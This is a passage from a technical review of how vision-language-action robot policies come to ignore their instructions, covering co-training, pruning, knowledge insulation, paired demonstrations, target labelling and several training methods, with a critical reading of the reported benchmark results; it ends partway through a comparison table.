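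Results from other pruning experiments are only partly consistent with this. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) reports that cutting the computation of π0 and GR00T N1.5 by more than a quarter lowered success only negligibly. But Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a method designed to avoid compute-intensive repairs after pruning, and even the lightest pruning lowered OpenVLA's LIBERO average from 76.5% to 70.4%. OpenVLA lost 5 to 7 points on every suite, including those where the task is clear from the scene, so pruning probably damaged mainly its general skill.

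### What co-training adds

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), from the Toyota Research Institute, is the largest controlled study of co-training. The researchers trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. All the policies used the same 3B backbone, so model size can't explain the differences in their results.

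The real-robot test is well suited to measuring instruction following. It used 15 layouts of six to eight objects, with three instructions per layout, each naming a different target. A policy that always did the same thing in a layout could satisfy at most one of the three. The score gives partial credit for incomplete tasks, so it also reflects some motor skill. The table compares each kind of data with training on the target robot's demonstrations alone.

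| Added data | Unseen tasks in simulation | Language following on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | Better | Better |
| VLM-written descriptions of robot demonstrations | Better | Better |
| Scripted descriptions of robot movements | Better, but by less | Better, but by less |
| VLM-written descriptions of human videos | Better | Better |
| Demonstrations from other robots | Better | Better |
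| Movement codes inferred from videos | Better only when robot data was scarce | Not tested |
| Robot movements as discrete tokens | No significant gain, and worse with FAST tokens | Not tested |

The most useful additions were the image questions and the two sets of VLM-written descriptions. The image questions and the video descriptions worked best when they were kept in training until the end, especially for objects absent from the robot data. None of the additions significantly changed success on familiar tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the benefit.

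Combining all the useful data gave 72.6% success on unseen simulated tasks and an average completion score of 69.4% in the real language tests. Lin and colleagues describe these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over the policy without co-training. If these are relative improvements, that policy scored about 53% and 48%.

The image questions that helped came from two datasets made for robotics, so "web data" describes them only loosely. The questions involve pointing to objects and judging spatial relations. Lin and colleagues didn't compare kinds of question, so a random sample of web captions might help less. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found that captions were the most useful addition to robot pretraining, but it measured task success rather than instruction following.

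It is also not entirely clear why co-training helps. Training on robot data alone left the backbone unable to produce any language, and Lin and colleagues suggest that restoring its understanding improves the policy. But each addition improved language following on its own, and only the image questions raised the backbone's scores on vision-language tests. Some of the benefit must therefore have another source, perhaps training on more objects and more ways of describing an action.

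*VLM4VLA* seems to contradict these results. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on similar questions, including one of the same datasets, improved its answers but not the CALVIN score of the policy built on it. The different backbones may explain the discrepancy. Qwen2.5-VL had already learned to follow instructions as a chat model, while Lin and colleagues started from a version of PaliGemma 2 that lacked this training and so had more room to improve. CALVIN also doesn't isolate instruction following the way their real-robot test does.

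### The same backbone with different training

In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a VLM's knowledge survives robot training. A robot had to choose one of three printed emojis named in the instruction. VLMs know emojis well, but robot data hardly contains them, so recognising one that is absent from fine-tuning depends on knowledge from the original VLM. The researchers separated this knowledge from motor skill by writing

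$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution} \times \text{recognition}$$

Execution is the share of trials in which the robot completes the movement at any emoji. Recognition is the share of those completed trials in which it chose the correct emoji. Guessing gives a recognition rate of about 33%.

All the policies in the table started from PaliGemma. On a real arm, each had 30 trials with emojis absent from fine-tuning.

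| Training | Execution | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot pretraining | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| No robot pretraining | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Co-training on emoji recognition | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Predicting discrete movements | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Also predicting movement codes inferred from videos | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

After ordinary robot pretraining, the arm always reached an emoji but picked the correct one barely more often than chance. The original VLM could correctly describe about 90% of these emojis, so robot training had made the policy lose access to knowledge its backbone had. A policy that skipped robot pretraining kept more of this knowledge, but it needed 20,000 fine-tuning steps, while the others had 5,000.

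Co-training improved emoji recognition when the model learned to name printed emojis on a table like the one in the test, but not when the researchers used plain emoji images instead. The experiment shows that co-training can keep a model's knowledge usable, but the training examples that worked closely resembled the test.

### Preserving features or training on paraphrases

Rephrase augmentation, which teaches a policy new wordings directly, might be unnecessary if the backbone kept its knowledge of synonyms. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this with three changes in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*. They added a frozen copy of the vision encoder beside the trainable one, wrote movements as strings of digits so that the policy could reuse its language abilities, and drew half of each training batch from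 image-and-text data.

The table compares their policies with ones trained on paraphrases. It gives success rates (%) in SimplerEnv, first with the original instruction and then with new paraphrases.

| Policy | Pick up a can | Move one object near another |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.7 → 12.1 | 60.0 → 42.1 |
| OpenVLA, trained on paraphrases | 30.6 → 38.9 | 56.5 → 50.0 |
| OpenVLA, three changes | 90.3 → 84.5 | 77.6 → 78.2 |
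| π0, trained on paraphrases | 84.3 → 42.2 | 78.5 → 58.2 |
| π0, three changes | 83.4 → 55.4 | 84.7 → 63.3 |

The changed policies did better on every paraphrased test without having trained on paraphrases. For OpenVLA, however, much of the advantage came from being better at the tasks in general. The version trained on paraphrases wasn't very sensitive to wording, but it was bad at both tasks. For π0, whose original scores were closer, the three changes helped when picking up the can. On the other task, both versions kept about three quarters of their success when instructions were paraphrased.

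The paraphrases test only wording, but a real-robot experiment comes closer to testing meaning. With a carrot added to the table as a distractor, the changed version of π0 picked up the knife in 28% of trials, down from 40%. The ordinary version fell from 24% to 8%, and often reached for the nearest object. Each figure comes from 25 trials. The tests of π0 applied all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one made the difference.

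### Knowledge insulation

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, addresses the damage at its source. In π0, the action expert starts from random weights, and its early errors alter the backbone through training. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, block this influence. In simplified form, their training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}}(\theta_b) + L_{\text{flow}}\big(\theta_a,\ \mathrm{sg}(h_b)\big)$$

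where θ_b and θ_a are the weights of the backbone and the action expert, and *h_b* is what the expert reads from the backbone. The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes *h_b* on unchanged but treats it as a constant in training, so errors in the second term adjust only the expert. The backbone still learns about control through the first term, by predicting movements as FAST tokens, and it trains on image-and-text data at the same time.

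In the company's own tests on real robots, with ten episodes per task, this policy followed instructions better than π0. For example, when told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish. Co-training on image-and-text data also gave good language following without the stop-gradient, and was especially important for objects absent from the robot data. Freezing the backbone completely did not work because its original features were insufficient for control.

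These gains don't show up on LIBERO-Goal, where the insulated policy scored 95.6% and π0 scored 95.8%.

FAST tokens helped here but gave no benefit in the Toyota study, which added them to training on continuous movements. With the stop-gradient, the backbone can learn about movement only from the tokens. Driess and colleagues also had trouble with language following on one task when they trained on both tokens and continuous movements without the stop-gradient.

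They acknowledge that language following is far from perfect, and suspect that correlations in the training data still lead the model to ignore instructions. Results from π0.5, which uses an earlier form of the recipe, support this suspicion. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, it still attended to the named object, but on LIBERO-CF it touched the requested object barely more often than π0.

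## Training data in which the instruction is necessary

If correlations in the demonstrations teach a policy to ignore its instruction, the most direct remedy is to change the demonstrations. Suppose a table holds a red cup and a green cup, and operators pick up each one equally often, always with the matching instruction. The first image is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the image will choose the wrong cup half the time, however long it trains. The policy has to use the instruction to reach the lowest training loss.

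For the instruction to be necessary, the same scene has to appear in the training data with different tasks, which is rare in existing datasets. Paraphrasing the instruction isn't enough, because the correct movement stays the same.

### Alternative endings for existing recordings

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add new instructions and movements to recordings that already exist. For a wheeled robot, the method works as follows:

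1. A program cuts each recording into pieces, mainly where the robot turns, and labels each piece with a simple command such as "turn left" or "go forward". It computes the label from the robot's path.
2. A small policy learns to carry out these commands. It is unlikely to ignore them, because they describe the movements directly.
3. At each cut, a VLM receives the camera image and a description of what the robot did. If the robot turned right into a hallway, the VLM might propose going to a door on the left, and it also names the simple command that would start this.
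4. The small policy produces eight steps of movement for that command. The image, the new instruction and the new movement become a training example.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the instruction reveals about the movement. If *c* is the simple command, then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \ge H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid v, \ell)$$

If three commands are equally common at one image and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the instruction carries at least 1.58 bits.

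In 135 real navigation trials covering 27 instructions, Glossop and colleagues report a 27% improvement over the same policy trained without the alternative endings. Their counts for individual instructions imply a larger gain, from 23 successes to 68, or 33 percentage points. But when the instruction was to move to the left or right of a pillar, successes fell from ten out of ten trials to two with the extra data.

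For manipulation, the researchers generated about 500,000 instructions with movements from the 60,000 recordings in Bridge and ran 60 trials per condition on a real arm. With no distractors on the table, the policy with the extra data succeeded 35 times and the policy without it 32 times. With distractors, the counts were 35 and 19, close to the doubling the paper reports. The near tie without distractors suggests that the extra data improved the policy's choice of task more than its general skill.

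Half of the net gain came from one task, putting a mushroom in a pot, where successes rose from zero to eight out of ten. The ordinary policy succeeded in eight of ten trials when told to put the mushroom on a plate, but never when told to put it in the pot or on a cloth, so it may simply have tended to use the plate regardless of the instruction.

### More tasks for each table layout

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 tasks to LIBERO scenes without moving any objects. The new instructions differ in meaning from the originals in four ways. The table gives π0.5's success rates in simulation before any training on the new tasks.

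| What changes | Example | New tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3 |
| Destination | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0 |
| Description of one of two identical objects | The bowl to the right of the plate instead of the one to the right of the ramekin | 5 | 11.0 |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7 |

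π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of trials on the new tasks, compared with 93.8% on the 40 original ones. Hou and Zhao conclude that it ignores destinations more than other parts of the instruction. But 12 of the 13 destination tasks use LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where π0.5 also failed in 157 of 160 trials when the object changed. Its higher average on object changes comes from the Object and Goal suites, so the difference between object and destination changes may be due as much to the scenes as to the part of the instruction that changed.

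They then scripted simulated demonstrations of 16 of the new tasks, about 150 per task in the full set, and fine-tuned π0.5 on different data mixtures.

| Tasks in training | Tasks tested | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same one | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new ones | 0 | 28.0 |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new ones | 0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | The 16 new ones | 26.2 | 6.2 |
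| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new ones | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% result is weak evidence that the policy uses language, since a policy can memorise a single task. The gain with five new tasks was real but small, and it nearly disappeared when the original tasks were added to the training mixture. On all 59 new tasks, the versions trained on 45 and 56 tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, about the same as π0.5 without the extra data. They also lost 4 and 8 points on the original tasks.

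Hou and Zhao's training method may explain these results, which they attribute to a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, on a single consumer graphics card with eight examples per step. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0.5 on only the original LIBERO tasks, using a different optimisation method. In a comparison by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, their model averages 41.7% on LangGap's three suites, against 24.8% for Hou and Zhao's 45-task model. π0.5 can evidently do much better on these tasks than it did after Hou and Zhao trained it on extra demonstrations.

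The simulated InstructMove tests are also evidence against a fixed limit. Zhao and colleagues trained a π0.5 policy with only 100 demonstrations per type of task. The policy reached the right object in 82% of trials when the instruction named a category, and in 81% when it had to choose among three objects of the same kind by an attribute such as colour or size. When the instruction used a spatial relation such as "left of", the policy reached the right one of two similar objects in only 46% of trials, no better than guessing. Making the instruction necessary pushes a policy to learn what the words mean, but the policy may still fail to do so.

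### Paired instructions from the same starting state

Ji and colleagues studied world action models, which are robot policies that predict future images as well as movements. They built RoboTwin-IF, a simulated dataset for a two-armed robot, in which every scene allows several goals from the same starting state. Paired instructions differ in one respect. Some pairs change the object, as in "Grasp and lift the white shoe" and "Grasp and lift the brown shoe", and others change the destination or the arm the robot should use. The generator uses the same layout for all the goals in a scene, so a policy can't infer the goal from the objects' positions.

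The dataset has 203,148 demonstrations, or about 469 hours, with 18,270 distinct instruction strings.

In a smaller experiment, Ji and colleagues took 50 scenes with two possible instructions each and trained three models on demonstrations of only one instruction per scene. One of the models, OpenWAM, succeeded in 99.0% of trials with the demonstrated instructions and 7.6% with the other instructions.

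Training OpenWAM on paired demonstrations raised its success in 16 held-out grasping scenes from 11.1% to 47.8%. Some of that gain may come from practice with this kind of scene and grasp, since the comparison model had no equivalent training on unpaired data.

To find out what had changed inside the network, Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from an object's image tokens whether the instruction asked for that object. Averaged over the network's layers, accuracy rose from 51.5% before the paired training to 77.5% after it, with chance at 50%. This is more informative than the near-perfect accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' classifiers, which were given the instruction's own tokens, because it shows that the training had connected the words to the right part of the image. Attention to the words that distinguish the paired instructions fell by about a fifth over the same training,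 so following instructions better didn't require more attention to those words.

### Marking the target without demonstrating the task

To record a paired demonstration, someone has to recreate the original starting state, which is often impossible for public datasets. Ji and colleagues therefore propose linear-decodability supervision (LDS), which needs no new movements. They pair a recorded image with a different instruction and mark the object or place it refers to. Training then minimises

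$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + 0.25\, L_{\text{target}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original demonstrations. The second measures the error of small classifiers, attached to three of the network's layers, that try to locate the marked target from the image tokens. Training on this second term updates both the policy and the classifiers, and the researchers remove the classifiers afterwards.

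With these labels, OpenWAM's success rate on the undemonstrated instructions rose from 7.6% to 54.4%, and its rate on the demonstrated ones was still 97.6%. On a real two-armed robot, the demonstrations for one task showed the robot pressing only a red button. When asked to press the green or blue button, OpenWAM and a second model, LingBot-VA, each failed all ten trials, and a third, InternW0-Δ, succeeded in four of ten. After training with LDS, each model succeeded in all ten.

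Ji and colleagues attribute this to competition between two signals in the image tokens, one for the requested object and one for the habitual one. At one layer of OpenWAM, LDS increased the average strength of the instruction signal from 3.4 to 14.1, while the component associated with habit fell only from 26.1 to 22.9. That component also includes differences in the objects' appearance, so it isn't a pure measure of habit.

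An intervention on OpenWAM supports the explanation. Without retraining the policy, the intervention used the simulator to locate the requested object and added 32 times the policy's own instruction signal to that object's tokens. The policy then completed the requested task in 70 of 132 trials, up from 5. The original policy had identified the right object, but too weakly to affect its choice.

### What the data costs

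| Source of the data | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New real demonstrations | A robot, an operator and repeated resets of the same scene | Slow to collect |
| Simulated demonstrations | Object models, scripts and automatic checks | May not match the real robot |
| Generated instructions and movements (CAST) | A VLM and a policy for simple commands | No images from the new path |
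| Target labels (LDS) | Recorded images and outlines of the objects | No demonstration of how to do the new task |

Simulation takes a lot of preparation before demonstrations become easy to produce. Ji and colleagues reviewed 575 object models by hand, and only about a third of the tasks they generated passed the physical checks. The resulting data can still be useful on a real robot. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on different data and ran 50 real trials with similar-looking distractors.

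| Training demonstrations | Reached the right object | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 19 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 200 simulated | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated | 28 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,000 simulated and 200 real | 34 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Simulated data did better than real data at equal size, but the difference could be due to chance or to the more varied objects in the simulated set. With ten times as much simulated data, reaching succeeded in only two more trials, while adding 200 real demonstrations raised that by another six, so a small real dataset seems worth collecting.

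Editing recorded images is another way to avoid new demonstrations. Xing and colleagues tried this with the real robot that had linked each camera view to one object, using an image model to generate each scene from the other camera's viewpoint. Success on the swapped pairings of view and object rose from 20% to 55%, but recording a third object from both views raised it more.

Labelling targets can also take manual work. Ji and colleagues' software labelled all 677 of their real button recordings automatically, but sent 545 of 1,034 recordings of a puzzle task to a human reviewer.

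### Wrong labels

When 11 people checked a sample of CAST's generated navigation examples, they judged about 70% of the alternative endings correct. Many of the incorrect ones would probably have driven the robot into something. The policy still improved and avoided collisions well.

Instructions that name the wrong task could do more damage. Suppose two tasks are equally common in a scene and 30% of the demonstrations are labeled with the other task's instruction. The instruction then provides only 0.12 bits of information about the task, down from 1 bit, and a policy that imitates this data faithfully will do the wrong task 30% of the time. The same errors would matter much less in a scene with only one task, because the policy doesn't need the instruction.

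*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such errors. For each camera and for the robot's joint readings, the method separately compares each recording with the 30 most similar recordings and with the average recording of each task. It then combines the results, giving more weight to whichever source points most clearly to one task. If the combined result disagrees with the written instruction, the method flags the recording and suggests another label.

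Holk and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of a set of real recordings of tasks with a bottle and a mug. Their method suggested the right label for 97.9% of the errors it caught. Correcting the data helped policies most where they needed language to tell tasks apart. The method requires a fixed list of tasks with several recordings of each, so it would suit LangGap's demonstrations better than CAST's half a million generated instructions.

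### New scenes and objects

CAST improved navigation in tests set in environments absent from its training data. In InstructMove's simulated scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 81% of trials when the object's category was new, almost the same rate as for familiar categories.

The LDS results need more careful interpretation because InternW0-Δ's training included target labels for 46 of the 50 tasks in LIBERO-CF. Ji and colleagues reported that it reached 74.6% on this benchmark, the highest score in their comparison. In a fairer test, they withheld all the labels from some scenes. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation.

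| Benchmark and policy | Without LDS, all tasks | With LDS, labelled tasks from new starting positions | With LDS, scenes without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF, InternW0-Δ | 23.5 | 79.1 | 67.7 |
| LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM | 5.1 | 66.9 | 49.6 |
| LIBERO-CF, LingBot-VA | 12.3 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| LangGap, InternW0-Δ | 37.5 | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| LangGap, OpenWAM | 19.9 | 64.7 | 39.2 |
| LangGap, LingBot-VA | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.0 |

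Much of the benefit carries over to unlabelled scenes on LIBERO-CF, but less does on LangGap, where InternW0-Δ scores only 8 points above its average without LDS. The 8-point gap is uncertain because the first column covers different tasks and the unlabelled LangGap scenes contain only 12 tasks. The unlabelled scenes also included only kinds of change that had labels in other scenes, such as a different object for the same plate. Ji and colleagues suspect that objects without any labels partly explain the lower scores.

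## Training methods that make the policy depend on language

Recording new demonstrations and labelling targets takes work, so several groups keep the existing demonstrations and change how the policy learns from them. The bound on mutual information implies that no training objective can make a policy depend on its instruction if every scene in the data has only one task. A training method can still make better use of the few frames in which the instruction matters, or preserve what the backbone learned about words in pretraining.

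### LangForce

*LangForce* starts from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)\, \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The first factor is a vision-only policy, which gives the movements that are likely in a scene whatever the instruction. The fraction compares how probable the instruction is with and without knowledge of the movement. For a policy that uses a scene shortcut, the fraction is always 1. Lian and colleagues therefore try to increase its logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides of the equation by the first factor shows that this is the same as

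$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}$$

If two tasks are equally common in a scene, the vision-only policy gives each a probability of 1/2. A policy that uses the instruction gives the correct task a probability of 1, so the log-ratio is one bit.

To get both policies from one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned query tokens to the backbone's input and pass only these tokens to the action network. Each token in the backbone can attend only to earlier tokens, so the order of the input determines what information the query tokens can contain.

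1. In the order image, queries, instruction, the queries receive only the image. The action network learns to predict movements from them, but its errors don't adjust the backbone, which therefore gets no reward for supporting the shortcut.
2. In the order image, instruction, queries, the queries receive both. This version runs on the robot.
3. In the first order, the backbone also learns to predict the words of the instruction, which come last. The ratio term uses this prediction.

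The third step doesn't match the derivation. The term that Lian and colleagues maximise is

$$\log p(\ell \mid v, h_v) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\log p(\ell \mid v)\big)$$

where *h_v* is the state of the queries in the first order, and sg is the stop-gradient operator from knowledge insulation. The derivation requires the probability of the instruction given the movement, but the demonstrated movement doesn't appear here. Lian and colleagues argue that the queries contain information about the action, because the action network predicts movements from them. But queries that have received only the image can't add anything to it, so for an ideal predictor the two terms are equal and the ratio is zero, whatever the policy does.

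The stop-gradient also makes the second term a constant. In effect, the method trains the backbone to predict the instruction from the image, and Lian and colleagues themselves warn that this can strengthen the shortcut.

Even the derived ratio might not help much, because its numerator is the ordinary imitation objective and its denominator depends on the language-conditioned policy only through shared weights.

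LangForce still did better than its base policy in SimplerEnv. The table gives average success rates (%) over four simulated tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 55.2 |
| Base policy, also trained to guess the instruction from the image | 56.9 |
| Query tokens only | 57.5 |
| Query tokens in both orders, without the ratio term | 61.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

More than half of the gain doesn't depend on the ratio term. Tripling that term's weight brought success back down to 61.6%, and Lian and colleagues used the weight that scored best on this benchmark. The base policy's average success rate is also uncertain. Lian and colleagues took baseline results from earlier publications, and the base policy's four scores are all multiples of 1/24. If those scores come from 24 trials per task, their average has a standard error of about five percentage points.

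Success on the eggplant task rose from 54.2% to 79.2%, which accounts for more than half of the overall gain. A different policy did well in this scene with Arabic instructions that it probably didn't understand, so the improvement may be in grasping rather than in following instructions.

On a real Franka arm, LangForce moved the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the base policy. With a block in a colour absent from fine-tuning, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the base policy in 2. The training data had 100 demonstrations for each of the four vegetables, all in the same scene, so both policies already needed the instruction to select the right one. Lian and colleagues report only how many tasks were completed, so their results don't show whether a failed trial involved picking the wrong vegetable or dropping the right one.

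### Vision first, language second

BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses the same factorisation to set the order of training. The policy first learns, without any instruction, which movements are possible in a scene, and then learns to choose among them.

The order matters because a new action expert starts with a large loss, and the image alone can remove most of it. In the earlier example of a scene with a 95% and 5% split between two tasks, the instruction can remove only the last 0.29 bits. If the first stage has learned everything the image offers and the second stage keeps that part fixed, only the instruction can lower the loss further. In practice, the first stage never learns everything from the image, so the second can still improve by using vision better.

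BayesVLA handles reaching an object separately from moving it. An existing model, AnyGrasp, proposes grasps from the image, and a small network picks the one that fits the instruction. For the movement after contact, Xu and colleagues train a trajectory generator on images alone and then freeze most of it. They add attention layers for the instruction and train these and the output layer on demonstrations held out from the image-only training.

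They also tried to measure how much uncertainty about the instruction remains when the image is known. A classifier that predicted the instruction from a random frame of their own simulated pick-and-place data had an average error of only 0.072 nats, which is too low for this task. Each scene has four objects and a random target, so if even a tenth of the frames don't yet show which object the arm will pick, the average error should be at least 0.14 nats. The classifier had probably memorised individual recordings.

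APT, their method from June 2026, applies the two stages to a more standard VLA:

1. With the backbone frozen, half of the action expert's layers learn to predict movements from images. The network masks the instruction completely, so none of it leaks in through the image tokens.
2. Xu and colleagues insert a new layer after each trained one and remove the mask. They then train the whole action expert on images and instructions, either with or without the backbone.

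Unlike BayesVLA, APT doesn't freeze the first stage, so the policy can keep using the image to lower the loss. Xu and colleagues rely more on starting the second stage with an action expert that can already control the arm. Its errors are smaller at the start of that stage, so it should do less damage to the backbone's knowledge of language.

The table compares the success rates (%) of versions of each method on the simulated pick-and-place benchmark. The one-stage version of BayesVLA adds language through guidance.

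| Policy | Seen objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesVLA, one stage | 84 | 52 | 48 | 46 |
| BayesVLA, two stages | 84 | 56 | 60 | 46 |
| APT, one stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| APT, two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |
| APT with knowledge insulation, one stage | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| APT with knowledge insulation, two stages | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |

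BayesVLA's second stage clearly helped only with new containers. BayesVLA's advantage over π0.5 is also doubtful, because on what appears to be the same benchmark, π0.5 succeeded with seen objects in 48% of trials in the BayesVLA experiments but in 84% in the APT experiments.

APT did much better with two training stages than with one in every test with new names. This gain seems to come partly from the layers added for language, not only from pretraining. When Xu and colleagues pretrained every layer and inserted no new ones, success with new objects was 56%, no better than with one stage, though it reached 70% with new containers.

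Success here already depends on the instruction because the target is random, but Xu and colleagues also scored language following separately from execution. APT and π0.5 both followed the instruction in 98% of trials with seen objects. APT followed it in 82% of trials with new objects in new surroundings, and π0.5 in 62%. The two policies differ in backbone and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two stages.

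A small test of default preferences compares one-stage training with APT's two-stage training. When told to move any of four cans, the one-stage policy chose the red one 61% of the time and the black one 36%, while APT sometimes chose each of the four. When the instruction named a specific can, both policies chose that can more often. The one-stage policy had learned a stronger preference among objects, but it could still respond to language.

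On a real arm, APT succeeded in 90 of 110 pick-and-place trials and π0.5 in 63. The difference was largest when one instruction described two tasks in a row. APT completed both tasks in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 in none, though each policy could do the tasks separately. Xu and colleagues attributed all 20 of π0.5's failures to language errors, such as putting every object in the first task's box.

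*LA4VLA* (2026) first trains a policy to predict movements from the instruction and the robot's joint positions, without images. This makes a scene shortcut impossible at that stage, but the policy can't learn to locate objects until vision is added later. The first stage could also encourage an instruction shortcut, since the policy can only learn which movements usually go with which words.

### Scrubbing the visual cue

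Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, make the shortcut harder to learn by disrupting the visual information it relies on. Their method, task scrubbing, attaches a small classifier to the average of the image tokens and trains it to identify the task. The visual part of the policy trains against it:

$$L_{\text{classifier}} = L_{\text{task}}, \qquad L_{\text{visual}} = L_{\text{action}} - w\, L_{\text{task}}$$

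Here *L*_task is the classifier's error and *w* sets the strength of the effect. Whenever the classifier finds a visual sign of the task, training changes the image tokens to hide it. The instruction stays the same, so it becomes the more reliable predictor of the movement.

The cue remains in the network, since a new classifier trained after the policy could still identify the task from the image. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing works by keeping the visual signal unstable during training.

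To test it, they trained policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, and then paired each instruction with the other task's cue. The cue was the camera angle in LIBERO-Spatial, the background colour in RoboTwin, and the colour of a cup together with a towel in the background on a real two-armed robot. The table shows the percentage of trials with each outcome, without and with scrubbing.

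| Policy | Conflicting cue: completes instructed task | Conflicting cue: attempts the cue's task | Matching cue: completes task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| π0, RoboTwin | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| SmolVLA, real robot | 47.5 → 92.5 | 27.5 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |
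| SmolVLA with an older backbone, real robot | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

This is strong evidence against the scene shortcut, because the test puts the cue and the instruction in conflict and records which one the arm follows. The results for π0.5 are weaker. On LIBERO, the policy from one of its three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell in both simulators.

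SmolVLA never followed the cue on LIBERO, even without scrubbing, though π0 nearly always did after training on the same demonstrations. With only its backbone replaced by an older version, SmolVLA followed the cue in 45% of trials. The backbone therefore affects whether the policy learns a shortcut available in the data.

Simply reducing attention to the image was less effective. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from action tokens to image tokens, π0 still followed the cue in 68% of conflicting trials and completed the instructed task in only 3%.

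Scrubbing requires a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments cover only two tasks at a time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose *w* for each policy by checking its performance on conflicting trials, which a developer with only biased data couldn't do. In a dataset with many tasks, the objects in view may legitimately help identify the task, and hiding them could make the policy worse at finding its target.

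The tests can't detect an instruction shortcut either. In RoboTwin and on the real robot, each instruction always refers to the same side of the table, so a policy could pass by memorizing which side goes with each instruction.

### Mismatched and paired demonstrations

Ordinary imitation learning trains a policy only on correct pairs of instruction and movement. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) adds mismatched pairs, made by giving a recorded movement a different instruction or an instruction a different movement. One classifier learns to judge whether a movement fits its instruction, and another learns to distinguish demonstrated movements from the policy's own. Their combined scores are the policy's reward.

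The policy then learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses the reward without running the robot. Its loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta A}\, L_{\text{flow}}\big]$$

where *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better a demonstrated movement is than the policy's typical one, and β sets how strongly it counts. The policy still imitates only the original demonstrations with their original instructions. The reward can therefore change how much each step counts, but it can't show the policy what to do when the instruction changes. It may help by giving more weight to the steps at which the movement depends on the instruction.

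Equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, addresses the instruction shortcut. It pairs demonstrations that have the same instruction but need different movements because the scenes differ, and uses both in the same training update:

$$L = L(s, \ell, a) + L(s', \ell, a')$$

On CALVIN, where the original data contains such pairs, this raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%. Each figure comes from one training run. Both terms are ordinary imitation losses, so the gain must come from which demonstrations are used in the same update or how often each one is used.

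Pairing helped less when the researchers also added new scenes. In the UR5e test with objects in new positions, the policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and pairing them raised it to 35.

### Comparing the methods on changed requests

The experiments in *LangForce* measure only overall success, so they can't show whether language following improved. LIBERO-PRO allows a better comparison because one test gives the policy an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, and another swaps objects while keeping the instruction the same.

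As *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* explains, the benchmark's released code gave policies the original instruction but scored them on the changed task, so a policy that followed its instruction would fail. The maintainers have acknowledged the error. It probably explains the 0% and 1% success rates that Zhou and colleagues reported, and the equally low π0.5 scores in the BayesVLA and APT comparisons.

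The table gives success rates (%) on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, in that order. The APT row reports the version that also trains the backbone.

| Policy | Different task requested | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as reported with APT | 1 / 1 / 0 / 1 | 20 / 17 / 38 / 8 |
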